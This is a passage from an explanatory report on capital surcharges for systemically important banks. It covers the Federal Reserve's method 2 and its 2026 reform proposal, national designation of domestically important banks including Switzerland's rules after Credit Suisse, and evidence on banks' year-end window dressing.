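| 130–229 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.75% | 10.0% |
| 52–129 | None | None | 2.25% | 6.75% |

In the 130–229 band, the lower reference score adds 1.75 percentage points to the surcharge and the new loss data add another 2. Heavy short-term funding would add 3.5 more, bringing the surcharge to 8.25%. Passmore and von Hafften estimated that in 2015 banks needed at least €175 billion more common equity to survive a crisis like that of 2007 to 2009 without bailouts.

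The optimistic column is meant for readers who trust the other post-crisis reforms. It keeps the reference score at 130 and uses the low end of the estimated chance of failure. Its surcharges are still higher than Basel's in every bucket except the lowest.

But all the loss data come from a banking crisis and its aftermath. They suit Passmore and von Hafften's aim of finding how much capital G-SIBs would need to survive a severe crisis without public help, but they are a poor guide to the chance of failure in an average year, which the Federal Reserve tried to estimate with 27 years of data. The results also depend heavily on modelling choices. The published version (Passmore and von Hafften, 2019) put the necessary increase at 3 to 8.25 percentage points, compared with 2.25 to 5.25 in their summary two years earlier.

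Passmore returned to the question with two other Federal Reserve colleagues in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge* (Jiron, Passmore and Werman, 2021). They used a longer loss history, with 2,404 annual results from 351 banks around the world between 1990 and 2018. They fitted the worst 7.5% of results with a fat-tailed curve, which makes extreme losses more likely than an exponential curve does. They estimated that a bank with no surcharge had a 2.15% chance of failing each year. Cutting the chance from 1% to 0.5% took 2.3 percentage points of capital, compared with 1.5 on the Federal Reserve's curve. Their equation gives a surcharge of 1.8% for a bank whose failure would do twice as much harm as the reference bank's, and 4.0% for one whose failure would do four times as much.

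They then tried two measures of harm. In one version, they chose the relationship between score and harm that best reproduced the existing surcharges. The average surcharge fell by 0.1 points, almost entirely because a new reference score of 150 removed three banks from the list. This version can show which banks are out of line with the others, but it can't show whether surcharges in general are too low, because it is fitted to their current level.

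The other version used CoVaR, a statistical estimate of how far the whole stock market falls when one bank's shares do very badly. The average surcharge again barely changed, but the banks at the top of the list bore more of the total. JPMorgan's surcharge rose from 2.5% to 5.81% and HSBC's from 2% to 3.51%, while Royal Bank of Canada's fell from 1% to 0.05%. Part of JPMorgan's increase came from removing the cap on substitutability, which had lowered its score by 128 points.

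CoVaR is at least independent of supervisors' judgement, but a fall in share prices is only loosely related to lost output and jobs. Jiron and colleagues also multiplied the estimate by each bank's market value, so a bank could look more dangerous simply because investors had become more confident in it.

### The case for lower surcharges

Banks' trade groups use the Federal Reserve's formula to reach the opposite conclusion. They point out that G-SIBs must now hold loss-absorbing debt (TLAC), which the 2015 calculation did not account for. The *Technical appendix* (2025) of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, assumes that this debt makes a G-SIB 30% less likely to fail and its failure 10% less harmful. Expected harm is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of what it was. Under the formula, the surcharge changes by 2.18 × ln(0.63), a cut of about 1 percentage point.

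The Forum then takes a quarter off the remaining surcharge because liquidity rules require banks to hold more assets that they can sell quickly. For a bank that would do four times as much harm as the reference bank, the surcharge would fall from 3.0% to 2.0% and then to 1.5%.

The argument is sound in principle, since a surcharge based on expected harm should fall when expected harm does. But most of the cut comes from the less obvious of the two assumptions about debt, that it reduces the chance of failure by 30%. This accounts for 0.8 points of the cut, while the assumed 10% reduction in harm accounts for only 0.2. Loss-absorbing debt mainly helps after a bank has failed. It can make failure less likely only indirectly, for example if bondholders who expect to lose money in a failure charge a risky bank more and so discourage it from taking risks.

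The liquidity adjustment has a different weakness. The surcharge depends only on the gap between the systemically important bank and the reference bank, and liquidity rules make the reference bank safer too because they also apply to other large banks. The trade groups also adjust for reforms that the old data don't reflect, but not for the rescues that made banks look safer in those data.

Campbell, Covas and Nelson, economists at the Forum and another trade group, argue in *Five questions for the Federal Reserve on the GSIB surcharge* that debt and liquidity alone justify a cut of about 1.5 points. They believe resolution plans have also reduced the harm of failure, and cite the Swiss regulator's 2017 decision to ease requirements for its G-SIBs because the banks had become easier to wind down. Six years later one of those banks, Credit Suisse, collapsed, and the Swiss authorities arranged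 a state-backed sale to UBS instead of carrying out the resolution plan.

For resolution plans to justify a cut of 1.5 points on their own, they would have to halve the harm of a G-SIB's failure.

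## Why are surcharges higher for American banks, and what would the 2026 reform change?

The Federal Reserve makes American G-SIBs calculate two scores and applies whichever gives the higher surcharge. Method 1 follows the Basel Committee's formula. Method 2 is the Federal Reserve's own formula and produces surcharges about twice as high on average. In 2025, JPMorgan Chase's surcharge under the American rules was double its Basel surcharge, according to Migliorato's *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring* (2025). A year later, six American banks faced higher surcharges under the American rules than under Basel's, and the gap was the widest on record, according to Walker's *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (2026).

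The two methods date from a 2015 rule, which remains in force. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed changes to method 2 that would lower surcharges overall. Its Board is due to vote on the final rule on 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

### How method 2 works

An American bank that scores at least 130 under method 1 is a G-SIB and must then calculate its method 2 score, as eight banks currently do. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) contains the March proposal and explains the existing rule.

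Method 2 keeps four of the Basel categories: size, interconnectedness, complexity and cross-border activity. It replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which the Basel score does not measure. This is money that a bank borrows for short periods from other financial firms and other sources less stable than household deposits. These lenders are the first to withdraw their money in a panic, which can force the bank to sell assets at low prices.

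The two methods also turn amounts into points differently. Method 1 divides a bank's amount by the latest world total. Method 2 multiplies it by a fixed coefficient, which the Federal Reserve set in 2015:

coefficient = indicator's weight × 20,000 ÷ average world total for 2012 and 2013

Method 2's formula uses 20,000 where method 1 uses 10,000, so the same share of the world total gives a bank twice as many points. The surcharge still rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points, as in the lower Basel buckets.

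Wholesale funding has a formula of its own, because there was no world total to compare it with:

funding score = weighted short-term funding ÷ risk-weighted assets × 350

The weights depend on the type of funding and how soon the bank must repay it.

This example uses an American bank with the same category scores as the invented bank from earlier, and with weighted short-term funding equal to 20% of its risk-weighted assets. It assumes for now that the coefficients reflect the same world totals.

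| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four shared categories | 186 | 372 |
| Substitutability | 36 | Not counted |
| Short-term wholesale funding | Not counted | 70 |
| Total score | 222 | 442 |
| Surcharge | 1.0% | 2.5% |

With risk-weighted assets of $700 billion, the bank needs $17.5 billion of extra capital instead of $7 billion, and most of the difference comes from the doubling.

### Why scores rise as the economy grows

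The Federal Reserve chose fixed coefficients so that a bank's method 2 score would depend only on its own activities. A bank can plan more easily if its score doesn't change whenever a foreign competitor grows or shrinks. But the coefficients are in 2012 and 2013 dollars, and the economy has grown a great deal since then.

Suppose the bank, its competitors and the economy all grow by 5% a year for ten years, about the average growth rate of American nominal GDP since 2012. The bank's share of everything stays the same, so its method 1 score is still 222. Under method 2, its points from the four shared categories rise from 372 to 606, while its funding score stays at 70 because it is a ratio. This brings the total to 676 and raises the surcharge from 2.5% to 3.5%.

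The bank's risk-weighted assets have meanwhile grown to $1,140 billion. It needs $39.9 billion of extra capital at the new rate, compared with $28.5 billion at the old one.

The actual scores have moved in this direction, though less steeply. The Federal Reserve found that the eight banks' combined method 2 scores rose by 18% between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. Most of the divergence followed the pandemic, when government support and monetary policy expanded bank balance sheets.

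One advantage of drift is that method 2 scores, unlike Basel scores, rise when all large banks expand together. But because the coefficients are fixed, the scores rise whether the banking system is taking on more risk or merely keeping pace with prices and output. The Federal Reserve acknowledged this problem in 2015 and promised to review the coefficients periodically.

### What the Federal Reserve proposed for the coefficients

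The March proposal would divide the existing coefficients by 1.2, to match the gap of about 20 percentage points that had opened between the two methods since 2019. It would then adjust them each year in line with nominal GDP, using a three-year average to smooth sudden changes. A bank's score would stay the same if the bank grew at the same rate as the economy, and rise if it grew faster.

This seems a better measure than the two existing ones. It removes the effect of inflation and ordinary growth, but still raises scores if the whole banking system outgrows the economy. If average GDP fell, the Federal Reserve would leave the coefficients unchanged, because raising them would increase capital requirements during a recession.

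The proposal replaces one from September 2023, which would have introduced averaging and smaller steps between surcharges but left the coefficients unchanged. The Federal Reserve never finalised that version and is rescinding it.

### Short-term funding

The existing funding formula can give odd results. Suppose two banks each have $150 billion of weighted short-term funding. One has risk-weighted assets of $500 billion and gets a funding score of 105. The other has risk-weighted assets of $1,500 billion and gets a score of 35, even though the same amount of money could leave in a panic. If the smaller bank issued long-term bonds to make $100 billion of new business loans, its funding score would drop to about 88, even though the bank had grown and its short-term funding had not changed.

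Under the proposal, the score would depend only on the dollar amount of funding, so both banks would score the same. The surcharge is supposed to measure how much damage a failure would do, not how likely a bank is to get into trouble. The dollar amount suits that purpose because the size of a forced sale depends on how much money leaves, though the ratio is arguably a better guide to the likelihood of trouble.

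The change would also use a new coefficient to reduce funding's share of method 2 scores from around 30% to 20%. The Federal Reserve intended the share to be 20% in 2015, but it had little data to work with.

Dropping the ratio would substantially lower the funding scores of banks with relatively small risk-weighted assets and raise the scores of those with large ones. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley would gain because they do a lot of securities business on comparatively small risk-weighted assets. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America would lose out, since their big loan books currently hold their funding scores down.

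### Averages, smaller steps and wider definitions

Most indicators currently measure a bank's position only on 31 December. Some banks shrink their measured activity around that date, so the Federal Reserve proposes using averages over the year. G-SIBs would average daily figures for items they can change quickly, such as derivatives and securities held for trading, and monthly figures for items that are harder to change or measure, such as Level 3 assets and cross-border claims. The Federal Reserve would also convert the world totals from euros to dollars at the year's average exchange rate instead of the 31 December rate.

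Method 2 surcharges would rise in smaller steps, by 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of score:

| Method 2 score | Current surcharge | Proposed surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 235 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 325 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 335 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

For a bank with risk-weighted assets of $700 billion, a rise in its score from 325 to 335 currently raises its capital requirement by $3.5 billion. Under the proposal, the increase would be $0.7 billion. The Federal Reserve has noticed that scores tend to cluster just below the existing boundaries, especially at the end of the year, and smaller steps would give banks less reason to keep their scores there. Method 1 would keep its wide buckets for consistency with other countries.

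The reform would broaden several definitions. Private equity funds, asset managers and exchange-traded funds would count as financial institutions, so a bank's dealings with them would add to its interconnectedness score. Cross-border activity would include derivatives. Method 1 would also include the trading-volume indicators that the Basel Committee adopted in 2018. Together with averaging, these changes would raise method 1 scores by about 6% and method 2 scores by 3% to 4%, which is not enough to move any bank to a higher method 1 bucket.

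### The estimated effect

The Federal Reserve estimates that the changes together would lower method 2 scores by 22%. The average surcharge would fall by 0.4 percentage points, and the eight banks would need $23 billion (10%) less capital for their surcharges. Method 2 currently sets the surcharge for all eight banks, but method 1 would set it for two of them after the changes.

The Federal Reserve also tested three other ways to correct the coefficients. Each estimate below includes the new funding measure and the other changes.

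| Correction to the coefficients | Fall in average surcharge (percentage points) | Fall in total capital for surcharges |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate them from recent world totals | 0.3 | 2.4% |
| Divide by 1.2 (the proposal) | 0.4 | 10% |
| Adjust for consumer prices since 2015 (34%) | 0.6 | 18% |
| Divide by 1.4, based on large banks below the G-SIB threshold | 0.7 | 22% |

The plain data update would follow the 2015 method most closely and give banks the least relief. The average surcharge would fall by 0.3 percentage points, but the total capital required would barely change. Because the average counts every bank equally, most of the relief must go to banks with smaller risk-weighted assets. One bank's surcharge would rise slightly.

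A weakness of a plain update, though, is that its result partly reflects the exchange rate. The world totals are in euros, and the euro was worth about a fifth less in dollars in 2022 to 2024 than in 2011 to 2013, so the totals grew much less in dollars than in euros. The Federal Reserve preferred its own correction, which it considered simpler and more closely tied to the recent divergence between the two methods.

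The consumer-price version would give banks more relief at first, but less in the long run because prices usually rise more slowly than nominal GDP.

### How much past growth to correct for

The banks' trade groups, the Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2026), want a much larger correction. They ask the Federal Reserve to divide the coefficients by 1.91, the factor by which nominal GDP grew between the end of 2012 and the end of 2025. They object that the proposal uses GDP to adjust for future growth but a different measure for past growth. They also point out that the proposal could miss growth in 2025, because the factor of 1.2 uses data up to 2024 and the yearly adjustment begins only when the new rule takes effect.

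The charge of inconsistency is fair, because if GDP is the right measure from 2027, it is hard to see why it should not also apply to earlier years. In the earlier example, the bank grew as fast as the economy for ten years, and dividing by 1.2 would undo less than half of the increase in its points.

But the real banks' method 2 scores rose by 18% in the five years to 2024, while nominal GDP rose by more than a third. Before 2019, the two methods' scores had moved largely in parallel. Dividing by 1.91 would therefore cancel the drift and also treat the banks as much less systemically important than when the rule began, because the economy had grown faster than they had.

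That view has some merit because a larger economy can absorb a given loss more easily, but a failed bank's creditors lose no less.

Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also criticizes the choice of 1.2. It cites testimony that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave to a House committee in June 2026. Bowman said that starting the comparison in 2019 was "the compromise that we were able to strike", because going back to 2015 would have cut capital further than some Board members wanted. The group argues that the public was told the figure came from analysis, and that a court could strike down a rule whose central number came from bargaining.

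The starting year matters less than the testimony suggests, though the testimony is awkward for the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve reports that comparing the two methods from 2014 also gives a gap of about 20 percentage points. A much larger cut would have required a different yardstick, such as GDP, and most of the money at stake depends on the decision not to use one for past growth.

### Whether the banks have become more dangerous

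Better Markets opposes the one-time cut to the coefficients because it believes the harm from a large bank's failure has grown. It reports that the G-SIBs' lending to nonbank financial firms rose by more than 50% in 2025, while their other lending did not grow. Bowman told the same committee that regulators had found it difficult to see where this money was going. Better Markets concludes that without better data, the Federal Reserve can't know whether the surcharges overstate the risk.

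The CFA Institute Systemic Risk Council (2026), a group of former officials and financial experts, also wants regulators to wait for data on these loans and to keep the total amount of capital unchanged by the reform. The proposal would partly address the concern, since lending to private equity funds would start to count towards the score. But it would also reduce the points for every dollar of interconnectedness.

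Better Markets bases its more radical argument on the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when the government protected even deposits above the insurance limit to stop the panic from spreading. It calculates that the bank would have scored at most about 19 under method 1. It argues that if the government will step in for a bank that size, the reference bank in the surcharge formula should score about 19 instead of 130, which would nearly triple the method 1 surcharges.

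This is a useful challenge to the cut-off of 130, but one rescue is weak evidence for such a large change. Several banks were facing runs at the time, so officials may have been responding more to the danger of a general panic than to the importance of that one bank.

The Council also disputes that high surcharges put American banks at a disadvantage. American banks' share of global investment banking fees rose from 46% in 2015 to 51% in 2025, while European banks' share fell from 29% to 21%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a serious handicap, though they don't prove that capital helped, since American banks also had a stronger home economy. The Council doubts that lower requirements would increase lending much, and notes that American banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026.

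The Dodd-Frank Act directs the Federal Reserve to seek capital requirements that rise in good times and fall in bad ones. Better Markets argues that indexing the coefficients each year does the reverse, because it cuts them fastest when the economy is growing fastest. The group wants to limit the yearly adjustment to 2%.

For a bank that grows in line with the economy, though, indexing keeps the surcharge steady through a boom. The objection is stronger for the system as a whole. Upward drift did add to requirements during expansions, and the tool designed for that purpose, the countercyclical capital buffer, has stayed at zero since the Federal Reserve adopted it in 2016. A 2% limit would preserve some of the drift. With growth of 5% a year, the example bank's 372 points would still reach about 497 after ten years. But raising the buffer would build up capital in good times more directly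 and openly, and would apply to other large banks too.

The two sides disagree over the coefficients but agree on some other changes. Better Markets supports the new funding measure, averaging and smaller steps, and wants the Federal Reserve to consider smaller steps for method 1 as well. The trade groups accept averaging but want less frequent measurements, such as monthly instead of daily figures for derivatives.

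### The timetable

The proposed changes would take effect two calendar quarters after the Board adopts them, or in mid-2027 if it adopts them in December. Because surcharges are based on earlier years' data, some banks' surcharges could rise under the old method shortly before the new one lowers them. The Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute want the Federal Reserve to prevent this by capping surcharges at their January 2026 levels until January 2029.

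## How do countries designate banks that matter only at home?

Many banks are too small for the global list but large enough to damage their own country's economy if they fail. A bank that a national authority designates for this reason is called a domestic systemically important bank (D-SIB). G20 leaders asked for rules on such banks in November 2011. The Basel Committee's *A framework for dealing with domestic systemically important banks* (2012), published eleven months later, sets out twelve principles but no formula.

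### What the principles require

National authorities must regularly assess how much damage each bank's failure would do to the domestic economy, and publish an outline of their method. The Basel Committee told them to consider size, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. It dropped cross-border activity as a separate category because cross-border activity mainly measures a bank's importance abroad. The extra capital required of domestically important banks must consist entirely of Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) and rise with the bank's importance, but the Committee set no minimum rate.

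The global list uses a single formula because it ranks banks from different countries against one another. The Basel Committee thought national authorities didn't need such a detailed method, since each one only has to judge the damage a bank's failure would do at home. It also thought national financial systems differed too much for such comparisons. Its main example was size relative to GDP. Assets of $100 billion are equal to half of annual GDP in a $200 billion economy but only 2.5% in a $4 trillion one, so the first country might reasonably designate a bank of that size even if the second would not.

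The Committee still wanted some common principles because a domestic bank's failure can hurt neighbouring countries. It also asked countries to assess the local subsidiaries of foreign banks, since a subsidiary that is a minor part of its parent may dominate a small country's banking system. If a bank is on both its home country's domestic list and the global list, only the higher surcharge applies.

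### Scores in the European Union

EU law calls these banks "other systemically important institutions" (O-SIIs), to distinguish them from the global ones. *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, part of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, bases designation on size, importance for the economy, cross-border activity and interconnectedness. It required the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervisors, to issue guidelines on applying these criteria.

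The EBA scores banks much as the Basel Committee does, but it uses national totals instead of the world sample and four equally weighted categories instead of five. Under the 2014 consultation draft of its guidelines, *GL on criteria for the assessment of O-SIIs*, any bank that scores 350 or more is automatically an O-SII. A score of 350 represents roughly 3.5% of the country's banking, so at most 28 banks in any country could reach it.

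A bank with 10 billion euros of each item the formula measures would score 2,500 in a country where each item totals 40 billion, and about 13 in a country where each totals 8,000 billion. The score therefore measures how much a bank matters within its own banking system, and is of little use for comparing banks in different countries.

National authorities can raise the threshold to 425 or lower it to 275 to suit their banking sector. They can then use their judgement to add banks below the threshold, but not banks that score below a much lower minimum set by the EBA.

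Countries use this freedom differently. Estonia weights the four categories equally and designates every bank that scores at least 350, according to the EBA's compliance table for its *Guidelines on the criteria for the assessment of O-SIIs*. Iceland, which is outside the EU but uses the same guidelines, treats the threshold as a reference point and leaves the final decision to a committee. The EBA later found that most, but not all, national regulators complied with the guidelines, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The national lists together contain more than 150 institutions.

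The guidelines cover which banks are designated, but the directive leaves the size of the buffer to national authorities, which can set it at up to 3% of risk-weighted assets, or higher with the European Commission's approval. Two authorities can therefore follow the scoring method exactly and still set very different requirements for equally important banks.

Within the banking union, the European Central Bank (ECB) can raise a buffer set by a national authority but not lower it. Since 2016 it has used a scale of minimum buffers to decide when to object. The current scale has six steps, from 0.25% for banks with the lowest systemic importance scores to 1.5% for those with the highest.

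In December 2025 the ECB also proposed simplifying the buffers by merging them all into two, one that authorities could release in a downturn and one that they could not. The O-SII buffer would become part of the second. The change would make requirements easier to understand, but it would not by itself determine how large the O-SII component should be, and it would need new EU legislation.

### Canada, Australia, China and India

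Outside Europe, some authorities use a detailed score and others simply name the banks that everyone already regards as the largest.

| Country | How the authority chooses | Banks designated | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Supervisor's assessment, dominated by size | 6 | 1% for all |
| Australia | Supervisor's assessment of four factors | 4 | 1% for all |
| China | Score with four equally weighted categories | 20 (2023 list) | 0.25% to 1.5% |
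| India | Score with 40% of the weight on size | 3 (2025 list) | 0.2% to 0.8% |

The flat rates in Canada and Australia are easy to understand, but they fit poorly with the principle that the surcharge should rise with a bank's importance. Royal Bank of Canada is several times the size of National Bank of Canada but has the same domestic surcharge.

China and India sort banks into bands with different surcharges. The State Bank of India has a surcharge of 0.8%, HDFC Bank 0.4% and ICICI Bank 0.2%. China's first list, in 2021, had no banks in the top band, which carries a 1.5% surcharge. The top bucket on the global list is also empty. China's largest banks are also G-SIBs, so the higher global surcharge usually determines how much capital they must hold.

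The surcharge can also be a small part of the extra capital that designated banks must hold. Canada's supervisor requires the same six banks to hold a further buffer, which it can vary between 0% and 4% as risks change. This buffer has been 3.5% since late 2023, so a table that lists only surcharges makes Canada look more lenient than it is.

### Size thresholds in the United States

The United States relies on size rather than a D-SIB label, and it has no surcharge for importance to the domestic economy. The Dodd-Frank Act's original threshold of $50 billion in assets put regional lenders under the same section of the law as JPMorgan Chase, which was about forty times larger than the smallest of them. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories.

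| Category | Banks covered |
|---|---|
| I | American G-SIBs |
| II | Assets of at least $700 billion, or at least $100 billion with $75 billion of cross-border activity |
| III | Assets of at least $250 billion, or at least $100 billion with $75 billion of nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposures |
| IV | Other banks with assets of at least $100 billion |

The categories depend on more than size. Northern Trust, a custody bank with well under $250 billion in assets, is in Category II because so much of its business is abroad. The requirements get lighter further down the table. Under the 2019 rules, for instance, Category IV banks faced the Federal Reserve's stress test every two years instead of every year. Silicon Valley Bank was in Category IV when it failed in 2023.

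Banks below Category I have individual capital buffers, but these depend mainly on how much capital each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. A D-SIB surcharge instead reflects how much a bank's failure would hurt others. PNC, with more than $500 billion in assets, has no such surcharge, while the smaller National Bank of Canada has one of 1%. The Basel Committee's reasoning about GDP can justify this difference, because PNC's assets equal about 2% of American GDP and National Bank's equal more than a sixth of Canada's.

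### Switzerland after Credit Suisse

The same reasoning leads to much tougher rules in Switzerland, where UBS has assets worth well over a year's national output. UBS is a G-SIB, but the Basel Committee's principles let a country set requirements above the minimum, and the Swiss government wants to do so because Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 and UBS took it over.

The dispute is about foreign subsidiaries. A Swiss parent bank counts its shares in them as assets, so if the shares lose value, the parent loses the same amount of CET1. Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026) reports that UBS must currently back about 45% of the shares' value with CET1 and can cover another 17% with additional tier 1 (AT1) capital, mostly bonds that absorb losses in a crisis. Ordinary debt can finance the rest.

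If a parent's foreign subsidiaries are worth 100 and lose 20, the parent's CET1 falls by 20. Its capital requirement also falls, because it has a smaller investment to back, but under partial backing it falls by less than 20. The difference comes out of the capital that supports the parent's other business.

| CET1 backing | Loss of CET1 | Fall in requirement | Taken from the rest of the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
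| 45% (current) | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The Swiss government proposed 100% in April 2026, with a seven-year transition. The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) explains that a bank in trouble should be able to sell its foreign subsidiaries, even at a loss, without weakening the parent. Credit Suisse could not do this, which contributed to its need for outside help. The Swiss central bank and the financial supervisor, FINMA (2026), support the bill.

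The government estimated that its package would add about $20 billion to the parent bank's CET1, though the shortfall would have been only about $9 billion if the rules had applied from the start of 2026. It expected the whole group's CET1 ratio to reach 15.5%, in line with foreign competitors.

economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, objects that neither international standards nor the rules in the EU, the United Kingdom or the United States require a full deduction for foreign subsidiaries. That is a fair point about competition, but few of UBS's rivals are so large compared with the country that would have to rescue them.

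Parliament has so far favoured a slightly weaker version. In September 2026 the upper house rejected 100% by 23 votes to 22, then backed 90% by 29 to 16 (EconoTimes, *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*, 2026). On 24 November the lower house's economic committee also chose 90% over 80%, by 13 votes to 12. The full lower house is due to debate the bill in December. If it agrees with the upper house, the bill passes. If it changes the text, Bilanz expects the two houses to resolve their differences in spring 2027. Once parliament passes the bill, 50,000 voters can demand a referendum on it.

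The Federal Council called partial backing ineffective, but the table shows that 90% backing removes more than four-fifths of the spillover from any given loss. UBS estimates that the 90% version would require about $16 billion of extra CET1. EconoTimes reported the bank's estimate that this would bring the total increase in its requirements since it acquired Credit Suisse to about $33 billion, including about $15 billion under existing rules.

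According to Colliander (2026), in *Bakslag för UBS*, the lower-house committee asked the government to examine a different way of valuing the foreign subsidiaries. This might lower the capital needed, but nobody has yet worked out by how much. The bill applies to all systemically important Swiss banks, but only UBS has foreign subsidiaries large enough for the bill to matter.

### Similar banks, different buffers

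In a 2020 report, the European Banking Authority (EBA) found that capital buffers for "other systemically important institutions" (O-SIIs) varied widely between EU countries, even for banks with similar scores for systemic importance. It recommended an EU-wide scale of minimum buffers.

Spain set CaixaBank's O-SII buffer at 0.5% for 2025, while Estonia required 2% from the local subsidiary of Swedbank, a Swedish bank. CaixaBank and the Estonian subsidiary each have assets worth roughly two-fifths of their country's annual output, so relative size cannot explain the difference.

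Local knowledge might help in designating these banks, because national officials are better placed than the Basel Committee to weigh domestic conditions. In Estonia, a handful of banks hold nearly all deposits, so the customers of a failed bank would have few places to go, and a small state has less money for a rescue. Spain has several other large banks that could take over some of CaixaBank's business.

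A less flattering explanation is that authorities go easy on their own country's banks when those banks compete abroad. Estonia loses little by being strict with Swedbank, since most of the cost falls on shareholders in Sweden. Spain's authorities have more reason to worry about handicapping a Spanish bank. The Swiss debate shows how strong this pressure can be. Artisan Partners, an American investor in UBS, urged the bank in September to leave Switzerland, and Colliander reports that UBS discussed moving its headquarters, for example by merging with a foreign bank. Switzerland has still moved towards stricter rules, but only after a disaster that its voters remember well.

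A country that sets a low O-SII buffer may still have strict requirements overall. Sweden's O-SII buffer for the Swedbank group is 1%, half of what Estonia requires from the subsidiary, but Sweden also applies a separate systemic risk buffer of 3% to its largest banks. It still matters which buffer a country uses, because EU law generally stops a host country from setting a subsidiary's O-SII buffer more than one percentage point above the group's. Sweden's 1% buffer therefore limits Estonia to 2%, even if Estonian officials think the damage from the subsidiary's failure would justify more.

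The published buffers alone can't show how much of the variation comes from local knowledge and how much from favouritism. The ECB's power to raise buffers but not lower them makes sense if leniency is more dangerous than strictness, since other countries share the cost of a failure but have no say in the home authority's decision. A scale of minimum buffers also lets Estonia be stricter than Spain, but makes it harder for any authority in the banking union to give a large home bank almost no buffer.

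## How do banks respond to being scored?

A bank can lower its score by permanently cutting the business that counts toward it, which is what regulators want. It can also cut that business for a few days around the reporting date and then restore it, a practice called window dressing. Or the business can move to firms that regulators do not score. Researchers have far more evidence on window dressing than on the other two responses, because they can compare a bank's year-end figures with those for the quarters on either side.

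### Lasting cuts

In February 2015, JPMorgan Chase told investors it would shed up to $100 billion of deposits that financial institutions kept with it beyond what they needed for payments and similar services. By the end of the year it had shed almost $200 billion and had also cut its derivatives and Level 3 assets. Its expected surcharge under the American rules fell from 4.5% to 3.5%. With risk-weighted assets of roughly $1.5 trillion, that reduced the capital it needed by about $15 billion.

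Liquidity rules that took effect that January also gave the bank a reason to make the cuts. It had to hold cash or safe securities against nearly all of these deposits, and those assets earned little with interest rates close to zero. After falling, the surcharge rose to 5% by 2025, partly because of the upward drift in method 2 scores.

The average score of the euro area's eight global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) declined between 2014 and 2017. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018), in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, took this as a sign that the rules were working as intended. That may be right, but scores are relative, so European scores would have fallen anyway as Chinese banks grew. GE Capital, a nonbank, made the most drastic lasting cut in size, breaking itself up after its designation.

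### What a few days of shrinking can save

The invented international bank from earlier scored 222, which put it in bucket 1. Suppose it would have scored higher for most of the year, when it has €24 trillion of derivatives instead of €20 trillion. It also has an extra €50 billion of short-term loans to foreign banks, funded by short-term deposits from other foreign banks. In late December, it lets the loans and deposits mature without renewing them and closes out some of the derivatives.

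| Year-end cut | Categories affected | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| €4 trillion of derivatives | Complexity | 3.7 |
| €50 billion of loans to foreign banks | Size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness | 5.7 |
| €50 billion of deposits from foreign banks | Cross-border activity, interconnectedness | 5.3 |

Without the cuts, the bank would score 237 and fall in bucket 2. With risk-weighted assets of €700 billion, staying in bucket 1 lets it hold €3.5 billion less capital. If a euro of equity costs 6 cents a year more than a euro of debt, as in the earlier example, that saves the bank €210 million a year. If the bank earns a margin of 0.2% a year on the interbank loans, giving them up for two weeks costs it about €4 million, plus whatever it loses on the derivatives.

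A bank that normally scores 290 could make the same cuts and drop to 275, but it would still be in bucket 2, with the same capital surcharge. Banks close to a boundary therefore have the most to gain. They can't know exactly how close they are, because their scores also depend on exchange rates and on what every other bank does, so a cautious bank will aim to finish well below the boundary.

Relative scoring also gives a bank a defensive reason to shrink at year-end. If its competitors shrink and it doesn't, its share of the total rises, and so does its score.

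### How much scores fall in December

Regulators outside the United States publish scores only once a year, so researchers have had to estimate scores for other quarters from banks' reports to supervisors.

Behn and colleagues studied 97 euro-area banks from late 2014 to the end of 2017. Twenty-two of them, including the eight G-SIBs, were large enough to have to report their indicators for the global assessment. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by an average of 2.3 basis points at banks that did not have to report, about 5.5 at the reporting banks that were not G-SIBs, and about 14 at the G-SIBs. Reporting banks made bigger cuts if their previous score was within 20 or 30 basis points of a bucket boundary. The published version, *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), also found larger cuts at banks that had more to gain and at those whose balance sheets were easier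 to adjust.

*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) extended the approach to 166 banks across the European Union and to early 2020. G-SIBs' scores fell by nearly 20 points on average at year-end, and some fell by more than 70. G-SIBs cut their derivatives and their lending to and borrowing from other financial firms much more than other banks did. The change in Level 3 assets hardly differed between the two groups, probably because a bank can't easily sell hard-to-value assets in December and buy them back in January.

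Garcia and colleagues asked what would have happened if the assessment had used figures from September or March. Up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year. Ten of them would have been in a higher bucket, and the other three would have joined the G-SIB list. The banks saved about €31 billion of capital in total, but this figure counts all 13 as if they had benefited at the same time, when between seven and ten did in any single year.

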